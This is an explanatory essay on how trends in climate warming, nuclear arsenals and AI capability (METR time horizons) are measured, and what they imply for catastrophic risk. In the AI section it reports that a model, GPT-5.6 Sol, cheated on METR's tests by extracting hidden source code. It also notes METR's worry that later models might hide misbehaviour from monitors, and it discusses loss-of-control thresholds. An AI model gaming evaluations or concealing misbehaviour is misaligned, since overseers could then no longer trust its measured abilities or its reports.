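Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked for changepoints, which are dates when the slope of a trend changes. They fitted connected straight lines to four temperature records that ran to 2023, and estimated the number and dates of the changepoints from the data. They found one changepoint in each record, between 1967 and 1973, and none afterwards. The year 2023 was far above the trend, but one hot year is not enough to show that the slope has changed.

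Beaulieu and colleagues' method guards against two errors that can produce a false trend. The first is ignoring autocorrelation, the tendency of a warm year to follow another warm year because the oceans respond slowly. Autocorrelation makes five hot years in a row weaker evidence of a trend than five independent hot years would be. When the researchers deliberately ignored it in the British HadCRUT record, they got several spurious changepoints, including an acceleration in 2012. The second error is picking the date of the change after looking at the data. Someone who searches fifty years of noisy temperatures for the sharpest bend will always find one, so the test has to require a sharper bend than if the date had been chosen in advance.

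In the HadCRUT record, the best-fitting slope was 0.19°C a decade up to 2012 and 0.29°C afterwards. That is an increase of about half, but the second slope would have had to reach 0.39°C to pass the test. Short periods contain very little information about a slope. If temperatures scatter independently around the trend by an amount s, then the standard error (roughly, the typical error) of a slope fitted to n years is about

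s × √(12/n³)

The error in a warming trend measured over the eleven years from 2013 to 2023 is about 0.1°C a decade, assuming a scatter of 0.1°C. That is as large as the increase the researchers were trying to detect. Doubling the number of years would cut the error by almost two-thirds. Beaulieu and colleagues estimated that a 35% increase in the warming rate that began around 2010 would become detectable only around 2035, but they noted that a change might already have happened.

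One alternative to waiting is to reduce the scatter. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output had affected each month's temperature, and subtracted these effects from five temperature records that ran to 2024. All three influences can be measured independently of global temperature. Foster and Rahmstorf then applied the same kind of changepoint test and found an acceleration beginning in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence in all five records. A second test, which fitted a smooth curve, gave over 98% confidence.

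They also repeated the test on the unadjusted data and got the same negative result as Beaulieu and colleagues, even with 2024 included. The disagreement therefore comes almost entirely from the adjustment rather than the extra year. Beaulieu and colleagues had written that including El Niño in the model would allow earlier detection. The two results are compatible, because a bend too small to detect amid all the natural variation can become detectable once the adjustment removes some of that variation.

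The second result is convincing only if the adjustment works well. In *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026), Lenssen, a climate scientist at the Colorado School of Mines, called the methods generally sound but noted that the adjustment is an estimate whose uncertainty Foster and Rahmstorf left out of their tests. The true confidence is therefore lower than they stated, by an unknown amount. They acknowledge that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in their data. When they left out those two years, only two of the five records still reached 95% confidence. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, was less sure of an acceleration when Live Science interviewed him for *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

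Later work has mostly strengthened the case for acceleration. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, tested for a gradually steepening curve instead of a sudden bend. With data to the end of 2025 and controls for El Niño and the sun, he found significant acceleration in all five records. Someone testing the data month by month could first have detected it between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in three records, but not yet in the other two. This monthly test used a stricter standard because it was repeated 432 times for each record. A more flexible version of the test, which estimated the shape of the curve from the data, also pointed to acceleration but detected it in fewer records.

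Vera-Valdés also proved that a changepoint test will find a break even in a trend that steepens smoothly, so the date of 2013 or 2014 need not mark any event. Using global averages may also delay the detection of acceleration. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026), a separate analysis of the HadCRUT data, found that acceleration appears earlier and more clearly in some regions, especially at high latitudes, than in the global mean.

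Satellites and ocean instruments provide evidence that doesn't depend on adjusted surface temperatures. They measure how fast the whole planet is gaining heat, which fluctuates less from year to year. Commenting on the 2024 paper in reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, one scientist noted that these measurements already showed the heating rate rising steadily. On balance, warming has probably accelerated.

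How much warming has accelerated is far less certain. The table shows four rates of warming and, for each, the year in which warming would pass 2°C if it continued at that rate from 1.4°C at the start of 2026.

| Rate | °C per decade | Year of passing 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate rate since the 1970s | 0.20 | 2056 |
| Forster and colleagues, human-induced warming | 0.27 | 2048 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf, changepoint model, typical record | 0.36 | 2042 |
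| Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, preferred model | 0.47 | 2038 |

*The kinematics of global warming* (Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) gives the highest rate, using models that let the level, rate and acceleration of warming all vary over time. Its estimate of the current level, about 1.40°C, hardly changed from one method to another, but its estimate of the current rate did. A flexible model can pick up a recent change quickly but can also mistake leftover noise in the last few years for a change, while a rigid model can be slow to pick up a real one. For example, Foster and Rahmstorf's smooth curve, which assumes that warming has been speeding up evenly since 1970, gives a current rate of only 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade, compared with 0.34 to 0.42°C from their changepoint model.

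These dates are not forecasts, because the rate of warming may not last. The leading explanation for the acceleration is cleaner air. Sulphate particles from burning coal and oil reflect sunlight, which offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases, and countries are losing that offset as they cut this pollution. If that is the main cause, the faster rate will end when there is little pollution left to remove. If the planet is instead responding more strongly to greenhouse gases than scientists expected, the faster rate could persist or increase. Foster and Rahmstorf did not try to decide between these causes.

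Climate models had already led scientists to expect some acceleration. In the simulations that Lenssen examined, the average rate rises from 0.18°C a decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, although individual simulations vary so much that the ranges for the two periods overlap. Someone who already trusted these models would have little reason to raise their estimate of climate risk after learning that warming had sped up by about this much. A rate of 0.47°C a decade, if confirmed, would be more surprising.

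### Warheads since 1945

The United States had two nuclear weapons at the end of 1945, about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, according to figures its government later declassified. During the 1950s the stockpile doubled roughly every 20 months. It peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967. The Soviet stockpile overtook it in the late 1970s and had grown to about 40,000 by 1986. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit that tracks nuclear forces, estimates that the world total peaked that year at about 70,300.

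The number of nuclear warheads at first grew like the start of an S-curve, but governments chose where it peaked. They could have built more, and they cut their arsenals steeply as the Cold War ended. Nobody could have predicted the peak or the decline by fitting a logistic curve to data from the 1950s.

In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, 83% fewer than at the peak. Their chapter appears in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They also produce the estimates published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), so agreement between the two organizations' figures is not independent confirmation.

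About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles, available for use. The rest were retired and waiting to be taken apart. The stockpiles break down as follows, with the figure for India taken from Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026):

| Warheads available for use | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | about 4,400 |
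| United States | 3,700 | about 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| France, United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea | 655 | about 665 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

(The last group's figure for 2026 is what remains when the others are subtracted from the total. In 2025 France had 290 of the 655, the United Kingdom 225, Israel 90 and North Korea 50.)

China's arsenal shows the risk of extrapolating from a few data points. SIPRI's estimate of China's warheads rose from 410 in January 2023 to 500 in January 2024 and 600 in January 2025, an average of over 20% a year. In the latest year it rose by about 3%. Kristensen and Korda expect China's arsenal to keep growing over the coming decade but to remain much smaller than those of Russia and the United States.

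### How the total can fall while usable stockpiles rise

A warhead passes through several stages. A state builds it and adds it to the stockpile, keeps it in storage or deploys it with a missile or aircraft, retires it, and eventually dismantles it. Building a warhead raises both the stockpile and the total. Retiring one lowers the stockpile but leaves the total unchanged, because the warhead still exists. Dismantling it lowers only the total. So:

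change in stockpile = warheads built − warheads retired

change in total = warheads built − warheads dismantled

SIPRI's estimate of the world's nuclear warheads fell by 54 between January 2025 and January 2026, from 12,241 to 12,187. Its estimate of warheads in military stockpiles rose by 131, while the number of retired warheads fell by 185. The total fell only because Russia and the United States were still dismantling retired warheads.

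The total number of warheads cannot keep falling once the remaining 2,400 or so retired warheads are dismantled, unless states retire more. It may start rising before then. Kristensen and Korda find that Russia and the United States are dismantling fewer warheads each year, and they think new warheads will likely outnumber dismantled ones soon.

The rise in the stockpiles is less certain than it appears in the table. Part of it comes from a reassessment of Russia's forces based on new information, not from new Russian weapons. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, roughly 200 more than SIPRI's estimate. That gap is larger than the estimated global increase for the year. The estimates will probably become less reliable, because New START, the last treaty that required Russia and the United States to declare their deployed strategic forces, expired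 in February 2026. The United Kingdom stopped publishing its numbers in 2021.

### What a warhead count leaves out

In a warhead total, a warhead in storage counts the same as one on a missile ready to launch. In January 2026 about 4,012 warheads were deployed, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. Leaders who can launch quickly have less time to discover that a warning is false. A state could therefore make an accidental war more likely by moving warheads out of storage, without building any new ones. China has long kept its warheads separate from its missiles, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may now have deployed up to 34.

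The count also doesn't show who owns the weapons. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown from four in 1962 to nine, which raises the number of possible pairs of nuclear opponents from six to 36. Most of these pairs are not rivals, but India is a rival of both Pakistan and China, and a war with either of them could start for reasons unrelated to the United States or Russia. Rivalries also affect one another. If the United States decides it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, it may want more weapons, and each of them may respond.

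Accuracy can matter more than the number of warheads. Weapons analysts rate a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, roughly by Y^(2/3)/d², where Y is its explosive power and d is its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance improves this score as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. As missiles became more accurate, states could retire large warheads and still threaten more of an enemy's silos. A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them early. Putting several warheads on one missile strengthens that reason, because an attacker can then hope to destroy several warheads with one of its own.

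Submarines are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which should make leaders less hasty. But modern missiles launched from a submarine near an enemy's coast can arrive much faster than missiles launched from another continent. Submarines can therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on where they patrol.

The warhead count also leaves out doctrine, a state's policy on when it would use nuclear weapons, and the people who operate the weapons. British submarine patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and now last 150 to 200, because repairs and replacements are late. The longer patrols did not change the number of British warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think they may have contributed to operating errors, accidents and personnel problems.

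### From a driver to the chance of catastrophe

Repeated measurements can show whether a driver of risk, such as emissions or the number of warheads, is rising or falling and how fast, if the change is large compared with the errors and revisions in the data. They can also set limits on the possible harm, since nobody can fire more warheads than exist. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires knowing how the driver affects the danger, which is much better understood for climate change than for nuclear war.

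Carbon dioxide emissions cause warming fairly predictably, so researchers can use emissions data to forecast temperature, with a range of uncertainty. Those data alone are not enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how likely extreme warming is and how badly societies would cope with it.

The chance of nuclear war in a given year has no such link to the number of warheads. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the world had about 29,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in 1986, when the count peaked. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in 1986 and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons.

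## Measurements of AI capability and the claim of exponential risk

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers must construct a scale to measure how fast it is growing. The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, usually given for a 50% success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and know little about the task's background. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that would take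 a new recruit two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need far less.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) sets out the curve it fits to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. METR picks the h and β that best match the model's passes and failures. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 80%, which is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

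The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish a task much faster than people do. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

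### The trend and its doubling time

METR fits its exponential trend to the horizons of successive leading models, plotted by release date. METR (2026) published these estimates in January:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

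The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. The next table shows METR's three doubling times and extends each from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
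| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

All three forecasts start from the same model, but after one year the highest is almost five times the lowest. A short window is more relevant to the present but includes only a handful of models, while a long window includes more models but mixes periods in which companies trained them in very different ways. The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

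The doubling time is still more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's testers had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice too long, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, including the uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

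An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious, because only recent models can complete them. METR timed people on 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take. If those estimates are too high, recent growth has been slower than it appears on the chart.

### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running short of them. None of its tasks took longer than 30 hours, so it had little evidence about the task length at which the best models' success rate drops.

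Claude Opus 4.6 shows how fragile the estimates became. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR instead counted the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its horizon dropped to 9 hours, even though its results had improved. This happened because a logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing an easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

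METR has warned since May 2026 that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often passed tests by exploiting flaws in them, such as by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calls this cheating. If it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discarded those attempts, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. If it counted them as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than a year's growth even at the fastest of METR's doubling times. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

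On 20 November METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

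The way companies train models plausibly explains this split. They improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and hard when nobody can tell for months whether a decision was good. METR's original tasks all had answers a computer could check.

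### One trend, three shapes

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from the results of many models. The best score has risen roughly linearly since 2024, by 14 to 15 points a year.

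The index and the time horizon show largely the same progress, although their curves have different shapes. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% follow yet another shape. METR's success curve shows why. Suppose that β is 1, that the 50% horizon also doubles three times a year, and that a test consists entirely of eight-hour tasks:

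| Year | Time horizon | Points gained on the index | Score on the eight-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 15 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 30 | 33% |
| 3 | 32 hours | 45 | 80% |
| 4 | 256 hours | 60 | 97% |

Each year, the horizon grows eightfold and the index gains 15 points. The test score gains 5 points in the first year, 47 in the third and only 17 in the fourth. All three columns describe the same models, but someone might conclude that AI is improving exponentially from the horizon alone, steadily from the index alone, or that it is stalling from the test score alone.

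Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure progress. This can happen quickly. On one of the public machine-learning tasks in METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, succeeded every time. A plateau at 100% reflects the test's limit and is not evidence that capability has stopped growing.

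Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like the one for temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same increase. Without such a scale, Lewis argues, the claim that AI capability is "improving exponentially" has no clear meaning. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better.

One advantage of time horizons is that they are measured in hours of human work, a real quantity that people pay for. But Nguyen and Fithian found that equal increases in the horizon aren't equally hard for an AI to achieve, which is the problem Lewis describes.

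### Is progress speeding up?

A trend can accelerate on any of these scales, and METR's shorter doubling times for recent years suggest that the time horizon has grown faster than its old exponential trend. The uneven scale doesn't explain this. According to Nguyen and Fithian, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so the horizon should have grown unusually fast through that range. Yet it grew faster on longer tasks. It doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which spanned most of that range, and about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which was beyond it. Comparisons between single models are rough, but this one suggests acceleration.

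One explanation for the faster growth is that companies rapidly increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning. Because this was only a small share of the computing power that went into a model, they could increase it much faster than their total supply of chips. Once the share is large, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, predicted for this reason that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

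METR found signs of a further acceleration at Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the company had not simply begun to increase its training computation faster. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research. If Anthropic's index relates to time horizons as Epoch's does, this speed-up would almost halve their doubling time.

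Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The evidence for acceleration also depends on models the public has never seen. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's conclusion convincing but accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

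Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the overall pace of progress had only roughly doubled. The employees may be overestimating, but both figures could be right. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI on that half could only double the overall speed. Further acceleration would then depend on how much of the remaining work AI can take over. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

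OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives more detailed data on how often the company's AI agents, models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, completed real tasks from its own research without help. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

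Whether this progress is fast depends on the success rate required. If we take the middle of each time band and draw METR's curve through the two points for each month, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to about 130 in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16, though these figures are very rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it was drawn from. The agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable at short ones, which may be why Naam, who judges progress at 80% success, finds it far slower than the forecasts.

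The cost of using AI could slow its growth. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. If use kept growing at that rate for a year, it would reach nearly $800,000 a day. Chips, electricity and money would run short long before then, although cheaper models could let researchers do more with the same budget.

### The argument for exponential risk

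Warnings about AI became more urgent in late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several, including one from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Most others who fear extreme risks from AI expect them to be a few years away.

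A risk can grow quickly without growing exponentially. The argument that AI risk is growing exponentially needs four premises:

1. Measured AI capability grows exponentially.
2. That growth will continue.
3. Danger rises in proportion to capability.
4. Safeguards do not improve fast enough to offset the rise.

### Does measured capability grow exponentially?

METR's measured time horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in under three years, which is far more than measurement error could plausibly explain. METR also tested straight-line and hyperbolic trends on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. The pattern isn't confined to software: METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in science questions and competition mathematics.

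But the tasks are tidier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and objects that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample of people. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 only 14 samples fell in the range from one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes.

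Naam compared the benchmark with work inside the companies. He estimates that AI models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, more than 30 times shorter than their benchmark scores would imply. He also argues that this gap is widening. If he is right, the benchmark exaggerates both how good AI is at real work and how fast it is improving, whereas a constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged.

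Capability also varies between kinds of task. According to METR's January note, time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models perceived images poorly. The premise is therefore sound for well-defined tasks on METR's scale, but it may not have a definite meaning for AI capability in general.

### Will the growth continue?

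The best reason to expect more growth is that the trend has already outlasted several changes in how companies build models. People who predicted it would slow have often been wrong. A METR researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative a month later.

Growth could become faster than exponential. If AI models do more of the research that produces their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Mother Jones reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, told readers that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. There is also a mathematical reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth on METR's scale. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the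 horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially to get there.

METR warns in a note that the data can settle little here. In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one number sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. Changing that number within its plausible range moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The time horizons measured so far hardly constrain it, because the disagreement is about tasks longer than any METR has measured.

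Growth will probably continue for another year or so, because neither METR's figures nor OpenAI's show a plateau. Beyond that, a forecast depends on whether AI can relieve the shortages of computing power and human judgement before they slow growth.

### Does danger rise in proportion to capability?

The weakest premise is that risk is proportional to measured capability. Proportionality requires both quantities to have a true zero, and the zero of the Epoch index is arbitrary. Time horizons do have a true zero, but METR explains in a note that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. An AI that needs help half as often may need more help each time, because the problems it runs into are more complicated. If useful work doesn't double with the horizon, there is little reason to assume that danger does.

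The premise is most plausible in cyber security, where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If an AI breaks into a given kind of system in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. So a model could be dangerous well before it is reliable enough for ordinary work.

Measured cyber capability has also grown quickly. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks these models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Its 2026 results were above that trend. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it treated all three versions as having "High" capability in cyber security as well as in biology and chemistry (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

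These results show that models can carry out longer and harder attacks in tests. The number of successful attacks on real targets also depends on who wants to attack, how well the target is defended and whether anyone notices in time. A longer attack might give defenders more chances to detect it. The cyber evidence supports the claim that the danger is rising, but no one has measured whether it rises in proportion to capability.

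Evidence from biology gives less support to the claim of exponential risk. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, and it published the results in 2026. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core steps. This was the trial's main outcome, and chance could easily explain the difference.

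The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. With so few successes, the true effect on the success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between a decrease of about 9 percentage points and an increase of 6, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The participants also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

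Still, the result weakens the case for inferring danger directly from benchmark scores. By mid-2025, AI models answered difficult biology questions very well, but this had not detectably improved what novices could do in the laboratory. Laboratory work may need skills that written advice conveys poorly. It also involves several steps, and someone with a 60% chance of completing each of five steps has only an 8% chance of completing them all. Improving the chance of success at one step therefore helps little if the others remain hard.

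The risk of losing control of AI is more likely to have a threshold, such as the ability to fully automate AI research or to evade human control over a long period. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and judged that it could not fully automate AI research. METR considered lack of capability the more important limit on the risk of losing control of current models.

Cotra's warning is also consistent with a risk that rises sharply at a threshold. She expects that if the feedback loop runs, it will produce AI systems able to overpower humanity. That could happen even if danger had not grown in step with capability beforehand, so rejecting the claim of exponential risk does not refute the concerns of the people who are most alarmed.

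### Do safeguards fall behind?

Safeguards include everything that keeps a capable model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does and repairing the systems it might attack. Even if danger without safeguards were proportional to capability, the remaining risk would grow exponentially only if safeguards failed to prevent that growth.

There are some signs that safety work is behind AI capability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up, so better training had not removed the problem. Effort on safety also seems to be growing more slowly than capability. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its staff devoted to safety and alignment, meaning research on making models behave as intended, rose by 77% from January to September 2026. That is a doubling time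 of about ten months, compared with three to six months for time horizons.

Comparing those rates can mislead, because weeks of work are a poor measure of the protection they produce. One good safeguard might block a whole class of attacks, while years of work on a bad one might achieve nothing. Defenders can use the same AI as attackers but can be slow to act on what it finds, because they have to change systems all over the world. In early December 2026, US security agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, after recent advances in cryptography and cyber security. In *AI #197*, Zvi took this as a warning about what AI may soon do, though he wrote before the details were clear.

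Researchers have no measure of safeguards equivalent to the time horizon for capability. The obvious one, a count of how often models are caught misbehaving, is hard to interpret because a fall could mean that safeguards are catching up with capability or that they have stopped working. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because a company able to catch crude deception would have a better chance of catching something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model appeared to misbehave much less often, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

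## Records of wars, near misses, disasters and AI incidents

Researchers who don't know how a factor affects a risk can try counting how often the harm occurs, as insurers count fires to estimate how often houses burn down. AI, climate change and nuclear weapons have not caused a global catastrophe, so researchers instead count the years without one, near misses and smaller disasters.

### A rate for something that has not happened

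Nobody has attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon since August 1945, 81 years ago. If the chance of an attack were p in every year, the chance of 81 years without one would be (1 − p)⁸¹. That is 19% if p is 2%, but only 1.6% if p is 5%. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that makes the record less than 5% likely. For n years without an attack, the highest value they keep is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3.7% a year for the 81 years.

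This limit is weak, because a 3.7% annual chance of an attack would mean a 31% chance each decade. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

How likely each rate is depends partly on how likely it seemed before looking at the record. The limit alone therefore doesn't mean that the rate is probably close to 3.7%, or that it has a 95% chance of being lower. Someone who starts by treating all rates as equally likely gets an average estimate of 1.2% a year, while another standard starting assumption, which favours low rates, gives 0.6%.

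The calculation assumes that the chance was the same every year. If it varied, the record still limits the sum of the yearly hazard rates to about 3, but that sum could be spread unevenly over the years. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. A chance of one in two would account for 0.7 of the sum in under two weeks. So most of the danger since 1945 could have come in a few crises.

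Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates of existential hazards. They rated simple extrapolation from historical records low for rigour, partly because it fails when conditions change.

### Is nuclear danger at its highest since 1962?

A period without an attack is even less informative about a trend. The chance of ten years without an attack is 95.1% if the yearly risk is 0.5%, and 90.4% if it is 1%, so such a decade is only about 1.05 times as likely at the lower risk. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely at the start of the decade should give the lower one a probability of 51% by the end. It would take about 600 years without an attack to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1.

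In October 2022, President Biden said the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban missile crisis. Politicians and analysts have often made similar claims since. If Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the yearly risk of a nuclear attack from 0.5% to 2%, five years without an attack would still be 90% likely, compared with 98% if the risk had not risen. The absence of an attack so far is therefore almost no evidence that the risk didn't rise, and the 60 years without one before the invasion are almost no evidence that it used to be lower.

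The claim therefore needs a lot of other evidence, because it compares the present with every year since 1962. Those years include October 1973, when the United States raised the alert level of its forces during the Arab–Israeli war; the tense autumn of 1983; and the military standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–02. Useful evidence would include the alert status of nuclear forces, how close nuclear-armed states are to fighting each other, whether their leaders can communicate in a crisis, and what those leaders have privately considered.

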